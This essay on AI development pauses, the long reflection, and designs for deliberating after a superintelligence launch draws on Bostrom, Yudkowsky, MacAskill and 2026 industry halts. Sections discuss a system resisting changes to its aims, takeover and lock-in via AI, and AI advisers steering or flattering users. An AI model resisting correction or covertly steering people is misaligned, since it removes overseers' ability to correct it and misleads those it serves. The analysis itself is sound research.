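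The American government was much less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal mainly to competition with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive. The White House did agree to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it backed a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators.

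On 30 November Anthropic announced two further delays. It had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely.

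The halts compare as follows:

| Halt | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 1974–75 | Some recombinant-DNA experiments | 7 months |
| Open letter, 2023 | Nothing at the leading developers | 6 months requested |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Some training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear |
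| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

These waits are short even compared with those in the models that favour speed. In Bostrom's detailed model, risks of 5% to 50% at launch justified pauses of 3.6 months to 1.3 years. On the impersonal view, the best wait in the main worked example was 23 years. But nobody had built a superintelligence in 2026, so these developers were at most practising for the pause the models describe.

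They were also pausing to gain better control of their systems and better protection against theft. None of them set time aside to decide what a superintelligent system should ultimately be for. Amodei mentions that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation about how people use AI. Altman came a little closer to the question of aims. As quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, he said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which he called "a very deep question".

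### How much delay a halt produces

A six-week halt may delay dangerous systems by much less than six weeks. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
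| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |

The postponement achieves so little in this model because research continues while the large training run is on hold. When the run starts, developers can use better methods and make up most of the lost time. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so its effects accumulate, although older AI models keep working in the meantime.

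Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and the longer estimates are medians of wide ranges. Amodei agrees that continuing research will offset part of the delay but not all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By Lifland's figures, research would offset about 94% of the six weeks. A short delay can still be useful if people use it to work on the right things. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

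Amodei and Lifland disagree more seriously about how much delay the world needs. Amodei believes that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years. They apparently expect safety research to progress at different speeds. If launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, it will be about 8% after two years of delay. If it instead halves every 2.9 months, as in one of Gan's scenarios, it will be about 0.03%.

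Rivals also need to know that a halt is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or could check when it began. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence. Amodei's outside evaluators could supply it if they had enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

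### Pausing at the wrong time

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and several depend on how governments design the pause.

If a pause came too early, developers would have little to study, and the public would conclude that it had been pointless and be less willing to support another one when it could help. A call for a pause that everyone ignores can also weaken support for a later one, because the people who gave the warning lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

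There is some evidence that unfulfilled warnings make people discount later ones. The Tech Trenches blogger dismisses the warnings of 2026 partly because he has heard similar ones from AI companies since 2019. But the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown in 2026, even though developers had ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe had followed. The security failures of that summer seem to have mattered more to them than the earlier warnings that came to nothing.

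Instead of choosing a date, developers could agree to pause when a system reaches a particular level of ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose limits of this kind, which could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI favours measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the score is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A threshold based on it could therefore trigger a pause too late.

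Pausing early also gives companies practice, an advantage that Bostrom's list omits. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day rule partly for this reason. A company that has never stopped using a new model for two weeks is unlikely to stop for a year without trouble.

Bad rules could do harm even if they were well timed. Bostrom worries that companies would spend their effort on paperwork without reducing the danger. Mowshowitz supports risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that an uncooperative company couldn't manipulate. Compliance with a ban on a particular activity, such as starting a large training run, would be easier to check.

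### Driving the work elsewhere

If one country stops, researchers and money may move to countries with fewer scruples, or the work may continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, the work may move from companies to the armed forces, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps weaker safety research. Even under an international agreement, some parties may cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

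The safest reply is for the leader to pause only while it stays ahead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic says it did something like this when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, giving up much of a several-month lead. But such a pause can't last longer than the lead, and Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap that short rules out most of the waits in the models.

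If American companies coordinated, they could wait for as long as the country's lead over China lasted. Mowshowitz thinks this lead is larger than Amodei believes and that there are ways to protect it, so he doesn't see China as a strong objection to an American pause. Lifland wants to wait many years and thinks the lead is far too short for that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would have American developers pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, with negotiations to follow. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

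Asking for a pause can worsen rivalry by drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That description had some basis, because Amodei also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Such restrictions could protect the lead that makes an American pause possible, but they also make China less likely to trust an agreement.

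The other political dangers on Bostrom's list come from opponents at home. AI companies might join forces to play down the risks and cut funding for safety researchers, or the debate might become too bitter for governments to pass careful laws. In 2026, however, the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, and the strongest public opposition came from the president. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign could help, because governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

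### Computing power that builds up during the pause

A pause on training may leave chipmakers and researchers free to continue their work. When the pause ends, developers can use far more computing power and better methods all at once. Bostrom fears that this sudden advance would be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

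For example, suppose that the computing power available for one training run triples every year. Without a pause, developers would scale up in three steps over three years and could study the result of each. After a three-year pause, they could scale up 27-fold in a single step.

Developers could avoid this by resuming gradually. They could train a system three times as large, study it, and then triple the size again, although competing developers would be tempted to skip a step. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. This would slow the improvement in methods too, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because research consists of many smaller experiments.

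If existing systems stayed in use during a pause, people would also keep some of the experience that Bostrom fears they would lose. Anthropic released new models in September and November 2026 while calling for a slower pace. Systems already in use would still add to the background risk during a pause.

### Enforcing a long pause

Somebody has to stop people who want to break the agreement to wait. Bostrom worries that a government would build a powerful system of control to do this and that society would drift towards totalitarianism. A global ban would extend the danger to everyone.

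Monitoring would be more or less intrusive depending on what inspectors needed to watch. Today's largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest centres were idle. That would require much less surveillance than most governments already carry out.

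The task would grow as chips and methods improved. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would need about 100 chips, and after 17 years a single one. Inspectors who started by watching a few giant buildings would end up having to watch ordinary offices and homes. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which anyone could run a superintelligence on consumer hardware and nobody could govern it.

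The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement eventually leads to the same problem. A government could slow the improvement by restricting research on chips and algorithms, but it would then be policing ideas as well as machines, which is harder to do in a free society. This objection therefore applies much less to a pause of a year or two than to one of several decades, which faces it in full.

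### A pause that never ends

A government might announce a short pause, then extend it each time the launch date arrived. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if nobody was being inconsistent. If the decision-makers were always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them might reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades and then hand over to successors who felt the same.

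Even a modest chance that a wait becomes permanent can outweigh its benefits. If a permanent halt is worth nothing, which is nearly true on the impersonal view, the value of a plan to wait should be multiplied by the probability that the wait ends. In the main worked example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years raises the overall chance of success from 90% to 96.7%, so the wait is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 7%. In the example with two sets of aims, a century of accurate study improves the outcome much more, so waiting is worthwhile with a chance of up to 30%, ignoring background risk.

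An expiry date would help by putting the burden on people who wanted to continue a ban. The ban could lapse every five years unless governments renewed it, but it might then end too soon if they failed to agree. It might be better to end the pause when another year of work would no longer improve the value of a launch enough to justify the risk of waiting, though people would still disagree about the measurements.

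Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, because someone would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could delay indefinitely. Such a body would also be the best protection against work moving elsewhere, so reducing that danger, which is also on his list, increases the danger of endless delay.

### Hanson's case against the long reflection

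Robin Hanson made a broader version of this objection in a 2021 blog post about the long reflection, whose supporters want to avoid irreversible changes until people have thought them through. Hanson replied that such changes happen all the time without anyone choosing them. Many small decisions can add up within a few decades to something that is impractical to undo, as happened when cities all over the world came to depend on cars.

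Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thought it would require a world government strong enough to stop people who wanted to live differently or thought the reflection had gone on long enough. He also thought the reflection would alter the values it was supposed to examine. People raised in an unchanging world devoted to debate might come to see it as ideal and never want to end it.

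If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. Suppose 20 groups of countries each had a veto and an independent 90% chance of being ready to move on. The chance that all 20 were ready would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Ord's proposal is less rigid than the one Hanson attacks. In *The precipice*, Ord expects people to keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice during the long reflection, and he expects many to take little interest in the reflection itself. Humanity would avoid only the steps that would close off large parts of its future. MacAskill's viatopia would be similarly permissive.

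This answers the objection that everything would have to stand still. But if ordinary life continues, fashions, economic pressures and new technologies will keep changing people's values, and some possible futures may disappear before anyone has considered them. That already happens today, and later generations can often recover part of what is lost. They could not do so if a superintelligent system enforced its original aims forever.

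The world would still need an authority to prevent forbidden steps, because a single group could launch a superintelligence or send out a spacecraft too fast to catch. Over thousands of years, many people would have the opportunity, and the authority would have to stop all of them. I think Hanson's objection to a reflection that long is convincing, unless technology makes enforcement much less intrusive than it would be today.

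Hanson's objection is weaker against a limited wait before launch. He accepted that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions, and a ten-year ban on one kind of AI system would fit that description. People could still argue, move, vote and invent nearly everything else. But ten years might be too short for much moral progress, so people who want to avoid the world government Hanson described may have to settle for less reflection than Ord hoped for.

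### Delay compared with a permanent halt

A century's delay loses about one part in 50 million of the cosmic endowment, but a permanent halt to technological progress could lose nearly all of it, because people would never leave Earth. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of some 10²² stars within reach. Bostrom therefore counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone on Earth lives well.

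On the impersonal view, a 1-in-50-million chance of a permanent halt is as bad as the resources lost in a century of delay. As far as resources are concerned, someone designing a pause should therefore worry much more about the risk that it becomes permanent than about whether it lasts ten years or fifty. Background risk is a separate reason to keep the pause short.

Initial popularity is unlikely to make a ban permanent. With a 10% chance of repeal each decade, a ban would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9^100) of lasting a thousand years. It would become permanent only if something kept the chance of repeal close to zero, such as a world government that nobody could remove. Most other failures to end a pause on time would cause a long but not permanent delay.

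The harm from a ban also depends on what it covers. If people gave up superintelligence but kept other technology, they might still reach other galaxies with ordinary science and machines. If they arrived 10,000 years later than a superintelligence would have, they would lose only about one part in 500,000 of the endowment. But they would first have to survive those 10,000 years, and a background risk of even 0.1% a year would make that very unlikely. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore lose most of the endowment if superintelligence was the only way to make civilisation safe or to travel between the stars.

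The distinction between a pause and a permanent ban matters much less on the person-affecting view. Almost everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years without a medical breakthrough, so a century's pause would deprive them of nearly as much as a ban would.

According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman end their November essay by saying that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of the future. If the only choice were between a permanent ban and an irreversible launch, the impersonal view could favour even a very dangerous launch. But a refusal to launch an unsafe system today need not be permanent. Later generations could still launch a better one, provided that those enforcing the refusal leave them free to do so.

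## Could the deliberation take place after the launch?

Refusing to launch keeps the choice of aims open, but it does nothing about background risk or the deaths of living people. A launch might also keep the choice open if developers made the superintelligent system safe, left its ultimate aims unsettled, and let people deliberate afterwards while the system protected them and helped them think.

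### The case for launching first

In the example with two sets of aims, launching at once was worth 0.64. Launching after a century of accurate study was worth 0.91, or about 0.82 with a background risk of 0.1% a year. Suppose the developer can instead launch a system that ends the background risk without committing anyone to either set of aims. People then do the same century of study under its protection and choose at the end. This launch is worth 0.91, more than launching at once or studying first under the background risk.

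Waiting had quasi-option value in that example because launching would have closed off the choice, as flooding the valley did. A launch that preserves the choice is more like cutting a firebreak to protect the valley while people decide what to do with it. Nobody has to settle values before such a launch, so the main remaining reason to wait is safety. In the main worked example, safety alone justified waiting 23 years at a background risk of 0.1%, but only one year at 1%. The one-year wait is close to the short pauses in Bostrom's models.

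The plan also removes much of the conflict between the two moral views. People alive today would get better medicine sooner, and the long-run future would still benefit from a long deliberation.

But the choice might not survive the launch. In a mild failure, the system might keep the likelier set of aims for good, which is worth 0.64 on average. In a worse one, it might settle on bad aims, worth 0.1. The value of launching first is then:

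| Probability that the choice survives | Mild failure | Worse failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, launching first is better than studying for a century when the choice has at least a 68% chance of surviving the launch in the mild case, or 89% in the worse case. If the background risk is 1% a year, studying first is worth only 0.33, and launching first is better even when the choice is much less likely to survive.

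Developers could also use a delay to raise the chance that the choice stays open after the launch. If that chance is 50% and only the mild failure is possible, another year of research is worth a background risk of 0.1% as long as it raises the chance by about 0.3 percentage points. Anyone planning to deliberate after the launch should therefore work on keeping the choice open before working on what to choose.

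### A system that works out what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes a system that would act on humanity's **coherent extrapolated volition**. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

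Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the general approach **indirect normativity**, in which developers specify a process for finding the right aims, rather than the aims themselves, and leave most of the thinking to the system. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) likewise presents Yudkowsky's idea as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine.

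Yudkowsky describes three warning signs that predictions about idealised people could go wrong. *Spread* means the system can't predict what someone would want. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he wants a banana only until he gets one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person as he is now.

The system would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. If the predictions were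 too uncertain, a newly launched system would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely.

Yudkowsky intends all this only as a starting point. The system would first work out how people would prefer their wishes to be combined, and it could then replace itself with one that combines them that way, so the programmers would not have to get everything right the first time. He was still revising the theory as he wrote, and warned that he might scrap it within a year.

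The developers would still have to decide whose wishes go into the first calculation. Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive and lets them decide whether to include chimpanzees later. He rejects a system that gives each person their own wish, because it would permanently fix the rules for how people affect one another. People could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. Infants are another difficulty, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult. If the system extrapolated only that mind, it might produce something very unlike a human adult.

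Starting the deliberation with living humans is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't neutral. If people would never choose to give chimpanzees a say, however much they reflected, the first decision about whom to include would determine whether chimpanzees ever get one.

Developers would also have to choose the conditions for idealising people, so Carlsmith's doubt about ideal conditions applies fully here. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one humanity reaches as long as life under it is good. The choice would matter a great deal to someone who thinks that most pleasant futures forfeit most of the attainable value.

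LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the system would be extremely hard to build, and human values might not converge. Yudkowsky's partial answer to the second is that the system would do less where people disagreed and leave options open until they decided. That would avoid imposing one side's wishes, but people would still have to resolve the disagreement themselves.

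### Whether anyone should check the result

Developers could let somebody look at the predicted future before the system acts on it. This person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, would answer only yes or no. But a good future might appall the judge. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be pleased that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage, as even many abolitionists might have been.

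A judge who is easily shocked could do more harm than good. Suppose the system finds the right aims 90% of the time, so that trusting it is worth 0.91. The judge blocks 80% of the bad outcomes but also 30% of the good ones. The outcomes that get through contribute 0.632, and the judge blocks 35% of all outcomes. Using the judge is better than simply trusting the system only if humanity's prospects after a blocked launch are worth more than about 0.79. A veto is most useful if people can safely repair the system and try again.

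The design might also reduce the pressure to race. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are about to launch a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake, and he asks what advice he and they would give each other. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its religion or politics, but both might accept a rule that included everyone and corrected their errors. If rival developers adopted such a rule and built equally safe systems, each would have much less reason to fear the other launching first.

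### A system that people can correct

In a second approach, people do the thinking. Developers launch a system with modest, provisional aims, and people change them as they learn more. This is hard because a system with fixed aims has a reason to resist any change to them. A system that values only making paperclips would judge new aims by how many paperclips they would lead to. It would expect fewer, so it would try to prevent the change.

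Yudkowsky says he recognised this problem early in his work and looked for aims that people could correct and that would stay correctable when the system rewrote itself. Otherwise, a system that accepts correction today might design a successor that doesn't.

Even if the system is perfectly correctable, someone must decide who may correct it. If only one person controls it, that person becomes a potential dictator at launch. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that dictatorship would probably reduce moral reflection as well as freedom. Moral progress often comes from having to answer critics, whom a dictator can avoid. He adds that the people most likely to seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

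Spreading control among many people makes a takeover harder, but it may also slow useful corrections. A system that could tell legitimate corrections from illegitimate ones would help. But developers would have to define legitimacy before the launch, and people might be unable to revise a mistaken definition afterward.

The risk of a takeover builds up over a century of deliberation, much as background risk does. If someone has a 1% chance each year of seizing the controls and locking in the system's aims, the choice of aims has only a 37% chance of staying open for the century. Even if the usurper kept the likelier set of aims, launching first would be worth about 0.74, less than the 0.82 from studying first at a background risk of 0.1%. Launching first would be better only if the yearly chance of a takeover were below about 0.39%, or below about 0.11% if the usurper's aims were bad.

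### A system that only prevents catastrophe

A third design would reduce existential risk and do little else. It might stop wars and engineered plagues, block the launch of any dangerous rival system, and leave people to run their own affairs while they deliberated. Bostrom's idea of a singleton that enforces only a few rules is similar.

Even with limited aims, the system would need enormous power. To prevent a rival launch, it might have to inspect every large data centre, and perhaps eventually ordinary computers too. Its makers would have to decide how much surveillance to allow it before they knew how hard rival launches would become to prevent.

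The system's designers would also have to define a catastrophe. Extinction is an easy case, but to prevent a permanent loss of humanity's potential, the system would need some idea of what that potential is. If billions of people joined a religion that forbade further moral inquiry, the system would be taking sides in the deliberation by intervening, but the deliberation might end early if it did nothing.

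Yudkowsky illustrates a related failure with the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and danger without regard for their freedom. A limited system would therefore need restrictions on how it could protect people, as well as a list of things to protect them from. Yudkowsky's sketch of a good place to live offers a starting point. It has a small set of general rules that people can learn and understand, and these rules don't try to manage the details of their lives. But he would leave such rules out of the initial system because they are guesses and may be hard to remove later.

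The system also needs a rule for when to end its protection. If it stopped on a fixed date, people might not be ready. If it judged their readiness itself, it would control how long the deliberation lasted. If people voted, a group that preferred the status quo could keep the deliberation from ending, which is the problem Hanson found in the long reflection.

The three designs leave different decisions to be made before the launch:

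| Design | Whose wishes count | How to idealise them | Who may correct the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | The population in the first calculation | How much knowledge and personal growth to add | Programmers at first, and perhaps a Last Judge |
| Correctable system | Those who control the system, and those they answer to | Left to people, with or without AI advice | The central question, including how to replace the controllers |
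| Limited system | Those who define catastrophe | Enough to tell a catastrophe from a welcome change | Whoever can end its protection |

None of these is as demanding as choosing a complete set of aims for the universe. But people have argued for centuries over who should hold power and how to remove those who hold it, so agreement might still take years.

### How advanced AI could preserve a mistake

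When people get these decisions wrong today, later generations usually have a chance to put them right. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how advanced AI could take that chance away. By their definition, which Forethought quotes, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. If a war decides which country will dominate the world, that country's government may change many times, but the war has still ruled out many possible futures.

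Powerful people have always struggled to keep their aims in force, because they die, their successors think differently, and later officials reinterpret their instructions. An AI system could avoid all three problems, as in the earlier example of an AI-enforced constitution. MacAskill adds that two countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

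MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and putting a copy in every important post. There would have been no successor to bring in different views. A ruler who could design the population might not even need secret police. MacAskill thinks people in such a dictatorship would probably support it, because they would have been designed to.

Well-meaning people could do something similar. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones accept better ideas. MacAskill suggests moral progress may work this way too. If parents could choose their children's values, they might pass on today's errors. Adults might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a religion or a political party.

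A takeover that looked temporary could end the deliberation for good, because a government could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first. If that chance stays at 10% in each period, the government has only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the chance halves each time, the government has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

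MacAskill expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, and there is some reason to doubt it because no past regime has brought about a similar fall. He replies that past unpredictability doesn't rule out the future settling, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot.

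Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, is less sure about lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since given a fuller account of how lock-in could work. It is still an argument about technology that doesn't exist, but a developer who plans to deliberate after the launch can't dismiss it, because the plan requires a system that can protect the deliberation for a very long time.

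People could use the same technology to keep the choice open. A treaty enforced by AI could forbid anyone, for the next hundred years, from permanently locking in their values, designing obedient citizens or extending a term of office. It would have to bind its own enforcers too, and people would have to negotiate it before anyone was powerful enough to refuse.

### Early claims to other star systems

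Space settlement could take away the choice sooner than changes in people's values could. Forethought cites calculations that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. If superintelligence caused a technological explosion, people might be able to send these craft surprisingly soon after the superintelligence was launched.

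The first claims to star systems could be permanent if the systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Under a finders-keepers rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins could keep almost everything. An auction would favour whoever is richest at that moment. A carefully designed allocation might be fairer, but MacAskill warns that a mistake in the design could last just as long. Owners could trade later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

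There is little reason to hurry this decision. A hundred-year ban on claims would lose about one part in 50 million of the cosmic endowment. In the two-aims example, a rush that gave everything to people with the wrong aims would lose 90% of the attainable value. A system that protects the deliberation should therefore prevent permanent claims as well as wars, so someone must add this to its instructions before launch.

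Humanity might collect resources and deliberate at the same time. The craft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive instructions from home, so people could launch the craft early and decide later what to do with the galaxies. This would avoid even the tiny loss from waiting. But whoever was entitled to send the instructions would effectively own the galaxies, and a fault in the design might be impossible to correct, since nothing could catch up with the craft.

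### The question put to Toby Ord

In March 2020, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum invited readers to send Ord questions about *The precipice*. One reader worried that humanity might have to make lasting choices just to reach existential security. For example, strict policing might suppress free thought, or developers might have to give an AI system values before anyone could reflect on them.

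Another reader, Rhyss, went further and argued that if people had a superintelligence that shared their goals, they might have little need to reflect, and it could speed up any reflection that remained. Rhyss concluded that a *long* reflection seemed to assume that nobody would build such a system, and that most of the work on values would have to be done before one was built. Ord planned to answer readers' questions on video, and the written thread contains no reply to this one.

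The two ideas are compatible if the system protects the reflection without deciding its conclusions. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes a description that allows for help from "improved cognitive ability", so not all of the idea's supporters pictured unaided people talking for thousands of years. But Rhyss makes a good point about order. If existential security requires a superintelligence, its developers have to make at least the decisions in the table above before the reflection begins.

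More recently, Ord has supported preparing now with a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, although he thinks AI that matches people at most tasks could easily be more than a decade away (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). If the moratorium held, some of the reflection could take place before any launch, which would avoid part of the problem.

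### Whether AI could compress the reflection

Early discussions suggested that the long reflection might take 10,000 years or more, according to the *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024). If an AI system thought a thousand times faster than people, it could in principle do 10,000 years' worth of human thinking in ten years.

The estimate assumes that AI can do all the reflection, but people may need to hear the arguments, try out new ways of living and see how children raised in them turn out. If 1% of a 10,000-year reflection has to happen at human speed, that part takes a century and the whole reflection about 110 years. If the share is 10%, the reflection takes about a thousand years, however fast the AI becomes.

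Faster thinking is also not necessarily more accurate. A study with 55% accuracy was worth nothing in the two-aims example, and it would still be worth nothing if an AI system finished it in an afternoon. A majority vote among about 160 such studies would be correct about 90% of the time if the studies were independent. But 160 copies of the same system would probably make the same mistakes, so their majority vote might be no more accurate than a single copy's answer.

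Mathematicians can check a surprising AI proof step by step, but if an AI system reached a surprising moral conclusion, people might have nothing to check it against except the intuitions the system had told them to reject. They could still benefit from AI that found contradictions, gathered evidence or pointed out options they had missed. AI would probably do most to shorten the factual parts of the deliberation, such as predicting how a proposed society would work.

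If AI can speed up deliberation, that also weakens the case for launching first, because systems well short of superintelligence might be able to do much of the work before the launch. At a background risk of 0.1%, cutting the 90% accurate study from 100 years to 20 would raise the value of studying first from 0.82 to 0.89. Launching first would then need at least a 93% chance of preserving the choice, even if failure was mild. If the launch did make the world safe, people would have little need to rush their deliberation afterwards.

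### How AI could steer the people it helps

An AI adviser could influence the result of the deliberation without lying, because it would choose which arguments people saw, in what order, and with which examples. Human teachers do this too, but their students later learn from other teachers. After a launch, most of humanity might rely on the same system, and its influence would be hard to notice if it had also shaped what people regarded as good reasoning.

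An AI adviser could bias the deliberation without anyone intending it. Training the system to give answers that users like might produce an adviser that flatters their existing views, and building in a particular moral theory might produce one that treats objections to that theory as weak. MacAskill points out that people's early choices about how to change their own minds could determine their final values, so a small push at the beginning might matter more than a large one later. He also expects powerful people to have superintelligent advisers that could explain how to stay in power.

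Yudkowsky suggests, as a general safety rule, trusting nothing until you can see that it works better than you do. People could test a system's moral advice by starting with questions whose answers they already had good reason to accept, and seeing whether the system reached those answers without prompting. This would catch crude bias, but a system could pass every such test and still mislead people on the new questions where they most needed help.

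People could also test for steering by comparing groups. One group might deliberate without AI while others used systems from different developers, and the groups would meet only after reaching their own conclusions. If each group agreed mainly with its own adviser, that would be a sign of steering. Suppose each of three advisers had a 20% chance of leading its group to the wrong aims. If their faults were independent, the chance of all three groups going wrong would be only 0.8%, but if the developers had used the same training data and methods, it could be close to 20%. Developers would therefore need to build and preserve several different advisers before the launch, because afterwards a single dominant system might be the only one available to build any others.
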